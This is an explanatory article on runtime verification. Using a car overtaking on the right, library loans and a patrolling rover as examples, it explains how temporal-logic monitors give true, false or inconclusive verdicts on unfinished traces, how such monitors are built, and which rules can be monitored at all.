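# Verdicts on unfinished acts: how monitors and shields judge behaviour before it is complete

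## Why can the start of an act leave open whether it is prohibited?

Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour while the system runs. In model checking, an older, related method, an engineer checks in advance whether every behaviour allowed by a model of the system obeys a given rule. Runtime verification looks only at the behaviour that actually occurs, so engineers can use it even where they have no model, as Bollig (2026) points out in *Runtime Verification*. The drawback is that this behaviour is unfinished. A system such as a car's control software may run indefinitely, and at any moment only a finite part of its behaviour has occurred.

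A trace is the sequence of states or events that a system produces, and a prefix is the part of the trace observed so far. A monitor is a program that reads the prefix step by step and reports a verdict on a rule. Most rules name an act type, a kind of act such as overtaking on the right, but the monitor receives single movements, such as a lane change or a little acceleration. A shield checks the actions proposed by a policy (the procedure a system uses to choose its next action) and blocks or replaces those that would make a violation impossible to prevent or too likely.

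The same movements can begin different types of act, only some of which are prohibited. A car that draws level with another on its right may be halfway through a forbidden overtaking, or it may be about to fall back, which no rule forbids. Its movements up to that point can be identical in both cases.

### A car passing on the right

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic forbids overtaking on the right except in congested traffic. *From Specifications to Behavior* (Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll, 2019) turns this rule into a logical formula. It describes a car's position relative to another vehicle as behind, left, right or in front, and treats overtaking on the right as the sequence behind, right, in front.

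Their letters carry no distances. The authors concede that "right" cannot show whether the other vehicle is level with the car or 30 metres ahead of it. Some invented numbers make the sequence concrete. Let d be the car's lead over the other vehicle in metres, with

d(t) = −15 + 4t,

so that the car starts 15 metres back and gains 4 metres every second. It counts as behind while d < −5, as right alongside while −5 ≤ d ≤ 5, and as in front once d > 5. A monitor that samples the position once a second gets this:

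| Time in seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead d in metres | −15 | −11 | −7 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Position | b | b | b | r | r | r | f |

The trace is b b b r r r f. The act is complete just after 5 seconds, when the lead passes 5 metres, and the monitor detects this at sample 6. If the driver instead eases off and drops back, the trace ends in b and the car has not overtaken anyone.

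Where the act ends depends partly on how it is defined. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found no explicit definition of overtaking in the Convention or in the German road traffic regulations. Rizaldi and colleagues had earlier formalised overtaking as the whole process of changing lane, passing and returning to the first lane, whereas German courts count only the passing. The car has therefore overtaken at sample 6 under the courts' definition. Under Rizaldi and colleagues' definition, the question is still open at that point and remains so for as long as the car stays in its new lane.

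The German rule also has exceptions, including acceleration lanes, dense traffic and built-up areas off the motorway. These are easier for a monitor to handle because it can check them at the time. The 2020 paper, for example, defined dense traffic as eight or more other vehicles within 20 metres. A monitor can't check whether the car will go on to get in front, because that hasn't happened yet.

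### Rules about order

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for writing rules about the order of events. It adds four operators to the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (¬, ∧, ∨, ⟹). Each formula is true or false at a given position of a trace.

| Symbol | Read as | True at a position when |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | φ holds at the following position |
| □φ | always | φ holds there and at every later position |
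| ◇φ | eventually | φ holds there or at some later position |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds there or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one |

Bollig adds bounded forms: "eventually within D steps", and likewise "always for the next D steps". In this notation the overtaking rule of Esterle and colleagues reads

¬congested ⟹ □¬(b ∧ ○(b U (r U f))).

Outside congestion, the formula forbids any stretch of the trace in which the car starts behind the other vehicle, stays behind until it is on the right, and stays on the right until it is in front. "Until" sets no limit on how long each stage lasts, so the formula catches slow passes as well as quick ones. "Until" also holds when a stage is skipped, so a trace that jumped from behind (b) to in front (f) between two samples would count as a violation whichever side the car had used. The car in the example is alongside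 for 2.5 seconds, so sampling once a second will catch it there.

The 2019 paper tried the formula on short traces, and the results show that the verdict can depend on the last letter. The trace b b r b satisfies the rule because the car moves up on the right but then falls back. The trace b r r f violates it. So does b r f r, in which the car gets in front and then drops back alongside, because dropping back does not undo a completed overtaking. The trace b r r b r f is also a violation, so falling back once does not permit the car to overtake on the right later.

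A second rule in the same paper forbids overtaking a vehicle that has a pedestrian crossing immediately in front of it. In two of the test traces, the car is behind the other vehicle for two samples, to its left in the third and in front of it in the fourth. Both traces have the car on ordinary carriageway for the first three samples. The car obeys the rule in the trace where it is still on ordinary carriageway in the fourth sample, and breaks it in the trace where it is on the crossing. An observer who had seen only the first three samples could not have told in which trace the car would break the rule.

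All of these traces are finite, because the paper checks planned manoeuvres before the car drives them. In one two-lane scene the planner produced 672 candidate manoeuvres over four seconds, and the checker rejected 32 that moved to the left lane and then began to overtake on the right. LTL is defined over infinite traces, so the paper extends each plan by repeating its last state for ever, which it warns can cause inaccuracies. The inaccuracies would be worse for a monitor that watches a car already on the road. Extending the prefix b b b r in this way describes a car that stays alongside for ever, which makes the formula true, although three seconds later the car may well be in front. This is the reason for the third verdict, "inconclusive", which applies to prefixes that some continuations would turn into a violation and others would not.

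A checker that forgets the past can miss a violation, which is the opposite of the error caused by guessing the future. The trace r r f f satisfies the rule because the car was never behind. A checker that started afresh at sample 3 of the example would receive only r r r f and report no violation. Esterle and colleagues noticed the same problem in planning and suggested including past states in the check. A move to the right lane may be legal by itself, and so may passing and moving back left at the next planning step, but the whole sequence is a forbidden overtaking manoeuvre.

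### Rules about quantities

In LTL, the car is either alongside or in front. Signal temporal logic (STL) instead uses the measured quantities. Its basic statements compare a real-valued signal with a threshold, as in d ≤ 5, and its temporal operators have time bounds, as in "always between 0 and 6 seconds".

Besides true and false, STL has a number called robustness: the margin by which a signal satisfies a rule, or, if the number is negative, the margin by which it violates it. Three definitions are enough for most purposes:

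- For a threshold, robustness is the distance to it on the permitted side. The statement d ≤ 5 has robustness 5 − d(t) at time t, and d ≥ 5 has robustness d(t) − 5.
- For "always", it is the minimum over the time interval, since the worst moment decides.
- For "eventually", it is the maximum over the interval, since one good moment suffices.

Suppose a rule requires that the car, while on the right, always keep d ≤ 5 during the first 6 seconds. The margin at time t is 5 − (−15 + 4t) = 20 − 4t, which is 20 metres at the start, 4 metres at 4 seconds, zero at 5 seconds and −4 metres at 6 seconds. The minimum is −4, so the car breaks the rule by 4 metres. The statement that the lead eventually reaches 5 metres within the same 6 seconds has robustness 4, the maximum of d(t) − 5. At 4 seconds the rule's smallest margin so far is still 4 metres, but this covers only the drive up to that point.

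### Beginning, completing, failing to follow up

Some prohibitions leave no doubt at the start of an act, because a driver breaks them simply by beginning it. Esterle and colleagues wrote the duty to stop for pedestrians at a crossing as a ban on a single state, in which the car is on the crossing and in front of a pedestrian. The car breaks the rule as soon as it enters that state, whatever it does next. Their later rule that a vehicle must not accelerate while another is overtaking it works the same way. Any acceleration above a set limit (0.5 m/s² in their tests) immediately violates the rule.

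A driver breaks the rule against overtaking on the right only by completing the act. If the driver never takes the last step, the earlier steps are lawful. A third kind of rule permits the act but requires a later one. Taking a library book, for example, is wrong only if the borrower doesn't return it. In LTL this rule is □(take ⟹ ◇return). It usually needs a deadline to be useful, because without one the borrower can always still return the book later.

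The wording of a rule does not always settle which sort it is. German law requires a driver who has overtaken to move back to the right "as soon as possible", which is a duty to follow up. In 2020, Esterle and colleagues relaxed this into a ban on moving back before there is a safe distance to the vehicle behind. A driver breaks the relaxed rule at the moment of changing lane, so a monitor can give its verdict immediately. When Esterle and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from Germany and China, roughly one in four lane changes broke the relaxed rule. The change made the rule easier to check, but a driver who never moves back now complies.

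### Doing and having done

Linguists have long worked on a similar puzzle about verbs, which is how "x was doing it" can be true when "x did it" never is. For example, it can be true that Mary was crossing the street when a bus hit her, although she never crossed it. Zucchi (2021), in *Progressive*, traces the puzzle back to Aristotle and credits its name, the imperfective paradox, to the linguist David Dowty, who introduced it in 1979. The question does not arise for many verbs, since anyone who was pushing a cart has pushed a cart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* lists walking and swimming among the activities, any sufficiently long part of which is the same activity. Crossing a street is an accomplishment, with a built-in end point, so someone who gets only halfway has not crossed. Dowty proposed that "she was crossing" is true if she reaches the other side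 in all "inertia worlds", possible worlds that match the real one up to that moment and then develop without surprises. Critics objected that if the bus is too close to stop, the unsurprising course of events is that it hits her, and yet she was crossing.

Prohibitions have the same ambiguity. "No overtaking on the right" can forbid having overtaken, in which case the car at 4 seconds, one metre ahead and still alongside, has broken nothing. The formula b, r, f uses this reading. The words can also forbid being engaged in overtaking. On that reading the car may already be in breach at 4 seconds, but this depends on what it would have gone on to do, or on what its driver intended, and the prefix b b b r r contains neither. The second reading therefore replaces waiting for the facts with a judgement about a continuation that may never happen, and the dispute over inertia worlds suggests how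 hard such a judgement is to make. For activities the choice of reading hardly matters. Anyone who is driving on the hard shoulder has already driven on it, so a driver breaks a ban on doing so as soon as they start.

If the rule forbids having overtaken, the monitor in the example can be perfectly accurate and still reach its verdict too late to prevent the violation. At 5 seconds the lead is exactly 5 metres and the trace b b b r r r still fits a lawful drive. At sample 6 the violation is certain, and braking then cannot undo it, as b r f r showed. A car that gains 4 metres a second cannot shed that speed in an instant, so any intervention to prevent the overtaking must come before the 5 seconds are up, while the verdict is still open.

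## What can a monitor conclude from an unfinished trace?

Five seconds into the example, after the trace b b b r r r, the driver can still complete the overtaking or drop back. A monitor needs an exact definition of "inconclusive" for such moments and a way to compute the verdict from a formula about infinite traces.

### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, compare several ways of reading LTL formulas on prefixes. One of them is LTL3, which the same three authors had proposed a few years earlier. It keeps the formulas of LTL and assigns a prefix u one of three verdicts on a rule φ:

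- true, if every infinite trace that begins with u satisfies φ;
- false, if no infinite trace that begins with u satisfies φ;
- ?, the inconclusive verdict, in all other cases.

A prefix with the verdict "true" is called a good prefix of the rule, and one with the verdict "false" is called a bad prefix. Bauer and colleagues credit these terms to a 2001 paper by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. Later events cannot change either verdict, because every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one.

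To apply this to the car, leave out congestion and passing on the left, so that each sample is simply b, r or f. The standing rule is then

□¬(b ∧ ○(r ∧ (r U f))).

The car violates this formula if it is ever behind at one sample, alongside at the next, and then stays alongside until it is in front. Unlike the formula of Esterle and colleagues, this one counts a violation only if the car is alongside for at least one sample, so a jump from behind (b) to in front (f) no longer counts.

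The verdict on this rule is "?" at samples 0 to 5, because the car could still drop back and stay there, or get in front. At sample 6 the letter f completes a bad prefix and the verdict becomes "false". The verdict can never become "true", because however long a car has obeyed the rule, it could still fall behind another vehicle and overtake it on the right.

A rule about one attempt behaves differently. Without the "always", the formula is

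¬(b ∧ ○(r ∧ (r U f))),

and it concerns only an attempt that starts at the first letter of the trace. The monitor for it must therefore start at sample 2, the last sample at which the car is behind. (Started at sample 0, it would report "true" at sample 1, because the car is not alongside yet.) The table shows both rules for the original drive and for one in which the driver brakes after sample 4 and is behind again at sample 8.

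| Sample | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car passes | b | r | r | r | f | f | f |
| Standing rule | ? | ? | ? | ? | false | false | false |
| One attempt | ? | ? | ? | ? | false | false | false |
| Car drops back | b | r | r | r | r | r | b |
| Standing rule | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| One attempt | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | true |

Once the car has dropped back, that attempt can no longer become an overtaking. A second attempt would need a second monitor. The standing rule in effect starts a new monitor at every sample, and its verdict stays open because another attempt is always possible. If the car stays alongside for ever, both verdicts remain "?", although that drive breaks neither rule. Some rules, such as the one about library books with no deadline, get no conclusive verdict on any trace. A later section discusses this difficulty.

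### Neither too early nor too late

Bauer and colleagues propose four maxims for any logic used in runtime verification. Two concern the operator "next" and negation, and the other two concern when a monitor should give a verdict. Impartiality requires a monitor to report "true" or "false" only if every infinite continuation of the trace leads to that verdict, so that it never has to withdraw one. Anticipation, conversely, requires the monitor to report a verdict as soon as every continuation leads to it.

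A logic with only two verdicts cannot be impartial, because it has to call an open case either true or false. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, for instance, defined a version of LTL that treats a finite trace as complete, so "r until f" is false unless f occurs within the trace. On b b b r r r, the standing rule therefore counts as satisfied, and one sample later it counts as violated. That would be acceptable for a log file that someone reads after the drive, but the verdict at 5 seconds would have badly misled a driver who relied on it.

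The same logic also fails to anticipate. It makes the formula "there is a next state" false on a trace of one letter, although a running system will certainly produce another. Conflicting rules are a more practical case. Suppose one rule requires a car that has drawn alongside to get in front eventually, □(r ⟹ ◇f), and another forbids it from ever getting in front once it is alongside, □(r ⟹ □¬f). In a long rule book, two such rules might appear many pages apart. Once the car is alongside, at sample 3, no continuation satisfies both, and an anticipating monitor for the pair reports "false". Two separate monitors would both report "?", because the first rule has no bad prefixes and the second becomes false only if the car gets in front. If the car stays alongside, neither monitor ever reports the conflict.

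LTL3 satisfies both maxims, so its verdict is "true" on exactly the good prefixes and "false" on exactly the bad ones. Anticipation is limited, though, because "every continuation" includes physically unrealistic ones, such as a car that is 5 metres ahead at one sample and 50 metres behind at the next. A monitor needs a model of the system to exclude these, and a later section covers such monitors.

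### Building the monitor

A monitor can't check infinitely many continuations that are each infinitely long. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, describes a construction that analyses the continuations in advance. It uses Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton may have several possible moves for the same letter, and it accepts a trace if at least one of its possible runs on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often.

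1. Translate the rule φ into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. Do the same for the negation ¬φ.
2. For each state of both automata, check whether the automaton would accept any infinite trace at all if it started there. Computer scientists call this an emptiness check. A program can do it by looking for a cycle that passes through an accepting state and that the automaton can reach from the state in question.
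3. Turn both automata into machines for finite traces, in which the accepting states are those that passed the check. The first machine now accepts a prefix if some continuation satisfies the rule, and the second accepts it if some continuation violates the rule.
4. Make both machines deterministic, so that each letter allows exactly one move. The usual method builds a new machine whose states are sets of old states. After each letter, its current state is the set of all the states that the old machine could have reached.
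5. Run the two machines side by side as a single machine, the product, with three outputs. It reports "false" if the first machine rejects the prefix, "true" if the second rejects it, and "?" if both accept. They cannot both reject, because every continuation either satisfies the rule or violates it. Finally, merge states that behave identically.

For the standing rule, the automaton for the negation needs four states: waiting, behind, alongside and overtaken. It may remain in "waiting" on every letter, and from there it can always go on to accept a trace in which the car overtakes later. So the second machine never rejects a prefix, which is the automaton's version of the fact that the verdict never becomes "true". The automaton for the rule itself accepts nothing once the car has overtaken. That state fails the emptiness check, and the first machine rejects every prefix that leads to it.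 After merging, the monitor has four states:

| State | After b | After r | After f | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no attempt under way | B | A | A | ? |
| B: behind | B | C | A | ? |
| C: alongside, having come from behind | B | C | D | ? |
| D: overtaken on the right | D | D | D | false |

The monitor starts in A, and the trace b b b r r r f takes it through B, B, B, C, C, C and D. Each step is a single look-up in the table, however long the drive has lasted. State C also solves a problem from the previous section, where a checker that started afresh at sample 3 missed the overtaking. The monitor only needs to store whether the car came from behind, not the whole past.

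This monitor is tiny, but others can be very large. The Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic can add a second exponential, so a formula of length n may need a monitor with on the order of 2^(2^n) states. That expression equals 16 for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 4 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Merging produces the smallest deterministic monitor for the given rule, but even that may be enormous. Bauer and colleagues derive a doubly exponential lower bound from Kupferman and Vardi's work, so better programming cannot remove the problem in general. They also list three ways around the bound: a weaker language that cannot express some rules, a language in which some rules take longer formulas, or several cooperating automata that need more computation while the system runs.

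### Why verdicts do not combine

LTL3 verdicts can't be worked out separately for the parts of a rule and then combined, as ordinary truth values can. The rule ◇p ∨ ◇¬p, "eventually p or eventually not p", is true before the monitor has seen anything, because the first state will either have the property p or lack it. Yet each half by itself is "?" at that point. In ◇p ∨ ◇¬q, where p and q are unrelated, both halves are again "?", but so is the whole rule. A table for "or" would therefore need two different entries for "? or ?".

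Bauer and colleagues used the still simpler p ∨ ¬p to show that nobody can define the semantics of LTL3 inductively, by building the meaning of a formula from the meanings of its parts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, reply that this holds only if the meaning of a part is one of the three verdicts. They instead give each formula two sets of finite and infinite traces, one containing every trace that is enough to establish the formula and the other containing every trace that is enough to refute it. They call the finite traces in these sets definitive prefixes, a more neutral name for the good and bad prefixes. A prefix that belongs to neither set has the verdict "?". On this view, "?" means that the formula has no truth value yet, so it is not a third truth value.

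*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the rules for combining the sets of traces that establish or refute a formula. Negation swaps the two sets. A trace establishes "φ and ψ" if it establishes both φ and ψ, so "and" takes the intersection of the establishing sets. For "or", their union is too small, so the paper uses a "definitive union", which adds every prefix whose infinite continuations all lie in the union. For the refuting sets, "or" takes the intersection and "and" takes the definitive union.

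That extra step settles the difficult example, ◇p ∨ ◇¬p. The traces that establish ◇p are those with a p-state, and the traces that establish ◇¬p are those with a state that lacks p. Their union contains every trace except the empty one. The definitive union adds the empty trace too, because all its infinite continuations are in the union, so the verdict is "true" from the start. For ◇p ∨ ◇¬q, the union leaves out the infinite traces in which q always holds and p never does. The empty trace can continue into one of these, so the definitive union leaves it out and the verdict at the start is "?".

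Amjad and colleagues prove that their semantics agrees with the original definition of LTL3 on every prefix, and they check all their proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They also show that the infinite traces in a definitive set determine its finite ones, so LTL3 contains the same information as ordinary LTL, arranged differently. The result corrects the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't reduce the computation that monitoring requires. The sets are usually infinite, and computing the definitive union still requires considering every infinite continuation, the same problem that emptiness checks solve in the automata construction.

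### Rewriting the rule after each state

Formula progression does without an automaton. After each state, the monitor rewrites the rule into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Kabanza and colleagues introduced the technique, and it has since become popular in runtime verification. The rules for rewriting are short:

- A plain statement such as b becomes true or false, depending on the current state.
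- "Not", "and" and "or" stay in place while the monitor rewrites their parts.
- ○φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)), where φ′ and ψ′ are the rewritten parts. Either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the "until" carries over to the next state.
- □φ becomes φ′ ∧ □φ, and ◇φ becomes φ′ ∨ ◇φ.

Write α for the forbidden pattern b ∧ ○(r ∧ (r U f)), so that the standing rule is □¬α. With obvious simplifications, such as replacing "true and φ" by φ, the example goes like this:

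| Samples | Letter | What remains of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | □¬α |
| 0, 1, 2 | b | ¬(r ∧ (r U f)) ∧ □¬α |
| 3, 4, 5 | r | ¬(r U f) ∧ □¬α |
| 6 | f | false |

The four formulas correspond to the four states A, B, C and D of the automaton. The formula at sample 5 means that the car must not stay alongside until it is in front, and must not start another overtaking on the right later. The formula for the single attempt lacks □¬α. If the car then drops back, the letter b makes r U f false, so its negation becomes true and nothing remains to check.

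The simplifications also affect how soon the monitor reaches a verdict. The formula ○a ∨ ○¬a, "a holds next or fails next", is certain to be true, but Amjad and colleagues point out that a simplifier that looks only at the present state will not recognise this until another state has arrived. They prove that a prefix is good exactly when progression turns the rule into a formula that every trace satisfies, and bad exactly when it turns the rule into one that no trace satisfies. The monitor still has to recognise such formulas, however they are written. With a weak simplifier, it stays impartial but may give its verdict late. Under the two conflicting rules from the imaginary rule book, what remains at sample 3 includes both ◇f and □¬f. If the simplifier does not detect that these contradict each other, the monitor may go on reporting "?" for as long as the car stays alongside.

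One complete simplifier translates the remaining formula and its negation into Büchi automata and checks whether either automaton is empty. The monitor then does much of the work that progression was meant to avoid, but only for formulas that come up during the drive. The formulas can also grow, because the rewriting rule for "until" keeps a copy of the original. Some developers of monitoring tools report that simplifying at every step keeps formulas manageable in most practical cases, but Grigore Roşu and Klaus Havelund warned that some still grow exponentially.

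### Automata and progression compared

Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, measured how the two methods compare in practice. Their traces eventually end, as the record of a business process does, and their monitors distinguish four states. Permanent satisfaction and permanent violation correspond to "true" and "false", and the other two states divide the inconclusive cases.

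In theory, both methods can require a lot of computation. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but once it is built, each step is fast. Progression needs no preparation, and each step takes time proportional to the size of the current formula. However, a step can double that size, so the formula may grow exponentially with the length of the trace. The monitor must also check whether any continuation could still satisfy or violate the formula, and the known methods for this can be very slow on large formulas. If the formulas are suitably simplified, there are only finitely many different ones, each corresponding to a state of the automaton. They eventually repeat, so the program stores the results of its checks and reuses them.

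The experiments used two sets of formulas. The first contained 1,744 formulas from the 2025 round of a competition for programs that construct systems from specifications. The researchers combined these with traces of 500 states to get 4,471 test cases. For the second set, they used a program to extract rules suggested by event logs of real business processes, then joined the rules for each log into one long formula. Monitoring these formulas on random traces from the same logs gave 3,637 cases. Each monitor had 180 seconds per case.

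Over both collections, progression finished 18% more cases than automata did. The difference was largest on the business processes:

| Method | Finished, of 3,637 | Median time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Automata, built with the Spot library | 2,621 | 0.01 |
| Progression | 3,535 | 0.19 |
| Both in parallel | 3,577 | 0.11 |

When the automaton method failed, it was almost always because the program ran out of time while building the automaton. Once built, an automaton was usually the faster monitor. On the competition formulas that both methods could handle, progression took about twice as long on average. The third method starts with progression while a second thread builds the automaton, and switches to it if it is ready in time. This method finished about 30% more cases than automata alone and was about 20% faster than pure progression.

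Progression struggled with permanent verdicts, which matters for prohibitions. In every case where it ran out of time and the automaton did not, the final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues attribute this to their satisfiability checker, which can find one suitable continuation more easily than it can prove that none exists. A permanent verdict requires that proof, whereas an inconclusive one requires only one continuation that satisfies the rule and one that violates it. A progression monitor may therefore be slowest just when the verdict becomes permanent.

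Some rules involve arithmetic, such as "x always increases, and x is eventually 2". If x goes from 0 to 3, the rule can no longer be satisfied, because x can never come back down to 2. A plain automaton misses this because it treats "x increases" and "x equals 2" as unrelated. Fixing this takes a further construction, which may never finish, and no method can settle every rule of this kind because the general problem is undecidable. On a small collection of 36 test cases from the literature, progression finished 32 and the best automata-based program finished 19. Progression was also faster on every case that both could finish.

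The right method for a car depends on how many rules the car has to follow and how often it uses them. The overtaking rule needs only four states, and a manufacturer could build that automaton once and install it in every vehicle. The experiments understate the advantage of building it once, because they timed each formula and trace as a separate job. A single formula for a whole traffic code would be more like those for the business processes, where automaton construction failed in more than a quarter of the cases. Progression can also report the state of each rule separately, which a single large automaton cannot easily do, so a driver could see which rule is now permanently violated.

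## What if the verdict stays inconclusive?

The rule about library books, □(take ⟹ ◇return), requires a return after every loan but sets no deadline. A monitor for it always reports "?" because every prefix can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule and in another that violates it, so no prefix is good or bad. The borrower can satisfy the rule by returning a book at every later step, since every loan then has a return after it, or violate it by taking out a book at every later step and never returning one.

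Bauer and colleagues make the same argument about a rule that every request must eventually be acknowledged, and they point out that such rules are common in practice. The overtaking rule also has the verdict "?" for most of a drive, but a single letter f can make its verdict conclusive. LTL3 uses "?" both when a conclusive verdict is still possible and when it is not.

### Which rules can a monitor decide?

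Amir Pnueli and Zaks proposed a test for this in 2006. A rule is monitorable after a given prefix if some finite extension of that prefix is good or bad. If no extension is, Bauer and colleagues call the prefix ugly: the monitor will report "?" from then on, whatever happens. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, distinguish rules that pass the test after at least one prefix from rules that pass it after every prefix. Amjad and colleagues add a stricter requirement, which gives three grades:

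- A rule is weakly monitorable if at least one prefix is good or bad.
- It is monitorable, in the usual sense, if every prefix has a good or bad extension. No prefix is then ugly.
- It is strongly monitorable if every infinite trace begins with a good or bad prefix, so that the monitor always reaches a verdict in the end.

The standing rule against overtaking on the right is monitorable, because a car can always fall behind another vehicle and then break the rule by overtaking it on the right. It is not strongly monitorable, because a car that never overtakes on the right never gets a verdict. The library rule is not even weakly monitorable.

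Combining weakly monitorable rules can produce a rule that isn't weakly monitorable. Suppose one rule requires a robot to inspect a tank again and again for ever, unless an alarm sounds at the second step. Another requires the same unless the alarm does *not* sound at the second step. Each rule has good prefixes, because its exemption may apply. Together they have none, because only one exemption can apply and the other rule still requires the robot to inspect the tank for ever. Amjad and colleagues prove that joining any finite number of monitorable rules by "and" or "or" gives a monitorable rule. This doesn't always hold for infinitely many rules. "Inspect the tank at least i times" is monitorable for every number i, but all these rules together amount to "inspect it infinitely often", which has no good or bad prefixes.

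Even so, monitorability guarantees little. The combined rule "never overtake on the right, and return every book" is monitorable because the driver can always still overtake on the right and break it, but its monitor will never detect an unreturned book.

### When can each verdict come?

It helps to look at the positive and negative verdicts separately. Havelund and Peled (2022), in *On monitoring linear temporal properties*, classify all LTL rules in this way. A rule is always finitely refutable if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. It is sometimes finitely refutable if this is true of some violating traces but not of others, and never finitely refutable if it has no bad prefixes at all. The same three possibilities exist for satisfaction and good prefixes. Crossing the two scales gives nine combinations, each of which contains simple rules about acts:

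| | Satisfaction always shows | Satisfaction sometimes shows | Satisfaction never shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation always shows | Return this book within 14 days | Do not complete this attempt to overtake on the right | Never overtake on the right |
| Violation sometimes shows | Return this book, and do not lend it to anyone before then | Keep this book at home or in the reading room until you return it, or leave it in the reading room for ever | Never overtake on the right, and return every book |
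| Violation never shows | Return this book some day | Return every book some day, or close your account some day | Return every book some day |

The rule in the centre has the form (p ∨ q) U r ∨ □p, which Amjad and colleagues take from Bauer and colleagues. The monitor reports "false" if the borrower loses the book and "true" if the borrower returns it. The verdict remains "?" both for a book that stays in the reading room forever, which complies with the rule, and for one that stays at home forever, which breaks it.

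The top row contains the safety rules, whose violations a monitor can always detect in finite time. *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* (Havelund and Peled, 2023) notes that practitioners usually concentrate on these. This focus suits prohibitions on completed acts, which are safety rules. Duties without a deadline belong in the bottom row, where a monitor can never report a violation.

All rules in the top row and the left column are monitorable, and none in the bottom right corner is. The other three cells contain both kinds, as Amjad and colleagues' comparison implies. The reading-room rule, for example, is monitorable because, whatever the borrower has done so far, either the monitor has already given its verdict or the borrower can still lose or return the book. Ferrando and Cardoso describe an unmonitorable rule in the same cell.

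### Giving up

Their example is a simulated rover that patrols a nuclear facility. It measures radiation and uses a camera to check tanks of radioactive material for damage. The rule, slightly shortened, is

low U ((high ∧ ◇decontaminate) ∨ (medium ∧ □◇inspect)).

Radiation readings may be low until a high or medium one occurs. After a high reading, the rover must eventually go to a decontamination zone. After a medium reading, it must keep returning to inspect the tanks forever. The monitor reports "?" while the readings are low, and "false" if any other event interrupts them. After a high reading, the monitor keeps reporting "?" until the rover receives the command to decontaminate, then reports "true". After a medium reading, the monitor can never reach a verdict, because a finite trace can neither prove nor disprove that the rover will inspect the tanks infinitely often.

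Engineers would normally discard such a rule as non-monitorable. Ferrando and Cardoso keep it and add a fourth verdict, "give up". In the finished automaton, they change a state's verdict from "?" to "give up" if no path leads from it to a state with the verdict "true" or "false". For an automaton with N states and E transitions, this takes time on the order of N² + NE at worst. N can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Ferrando and Cardoso consider this less of a limitation in practice because most rules are short. Once the monitor reports "give up", the rover can use the monitor's memory and computing time for something else. For the simpler rule □◇inspect, this happens before the rover has moved.

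*Four-Valued Monitorability of ω-Regular Languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) splits the inconclusive verdict "?" into four cases, depending on whether only "true", only "false", both or neither is still possible. For the standing rule against overtaking on the right, only "false" is still possible at samples 0 to 5. For a single attempt that has reached sample 3, both verdicts are still possible, and for the library rule neither is.

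Programmers can use this information before the system runs. If "true" can never come, they don't need to write code to handle it. The information can also expose a mistake in the formula. Chen and colleagues describe a programmer who wants a rule about one registration of a software component but accidentally puts "always" in front of it. Both formulas are monitorable, so testing for monitorability doesn't reveal the mistake. Checking which verdicts are possible does, because the mistaken formula can never get "true", while the intended one can get either verdict. This can also save a lot of resources while the system runs, because some tools create a separate monitor for every combination of, say, a component and an event, and can delete each one once it can no longer reach a verdict.

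None of this shows how close a violation is. In the four-state monitor for overtaking, the verdict "only false can still come" applies both to a car that is far behind and to one that is about to get in front. Giving up also leaves a duty unchecked. After a medium reading, the rover may never inspect another tank, and the monitor won't report it. An operator who cares about the inspections has to specify how often they should happen.

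### Setting a deadline

Write ◇≤k for "eventually, within k steps". With a deadline, the library rule becomes

□(take ⟹ ◇≤k return).

A loan followed by k steps without a return is now a bad prefix, so the rule moves from the bottom right corner of the table to the top right. The rule still has no good prefixes, because the borrower can always take out another book and keep it too long. For a single loan, the monitor reaches a verdict within k steps.

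The monitor must count the steps since the oldest open loan, but this needs only k + 2 states: one for no open loan, k for waiting and one for a violation. With a 14-day limit and one observation a day, that makes 16 states. Even with the deadline, one return counts for every earlier loan, so a borrower with three books could satisfy the formula by returning one. A library would therefore need a separate monitor for each book.

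*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) gives a way to calculate the horizon, the longest a monitor may have to wait for a verdict, when every temporal operator has a time limit. A plain statement has a horizon of 0. "And" and "or" take the larger horizon of their two parts, and "always" or "eventually" up to time b adds b to the horizon of whatever follows it. If a borrower must return a book within 14 days and a librarian must reshelve it within 2 days of the return, the horizon is 14 + 2 = 16 days, although the verdict may come sooner. The calculation assumes that observations keep arriving. If the monitor reads only events, and no event occurs after the deadline, it needs a clock to detect that the time is up.

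The deadline rule is stricter than the original. Every trace that meets the deadline also satisfies □(take ⟹ ◇return), but a borrower who returns a book on day 15 satisfies only the original. No choice of k makes the two rules equivalent. Increasing k reduces the number of late returns that count as violations, but it also delays the verdict on borrowers who never return their books.

Lanotte's case study shows how much can depend on this number. It uses a simulated record of 30,000 hospital alarms for low blood oxygen, each of which requires a documented intervention. One version of the rule allows between one and three time steps for it, and the other between one and eight. Suppose the staff intervene six steps after an alarm, and the monitor receives one observation per step:

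| Steps since the alarm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 3 | ? | ? | false | false | false | false |
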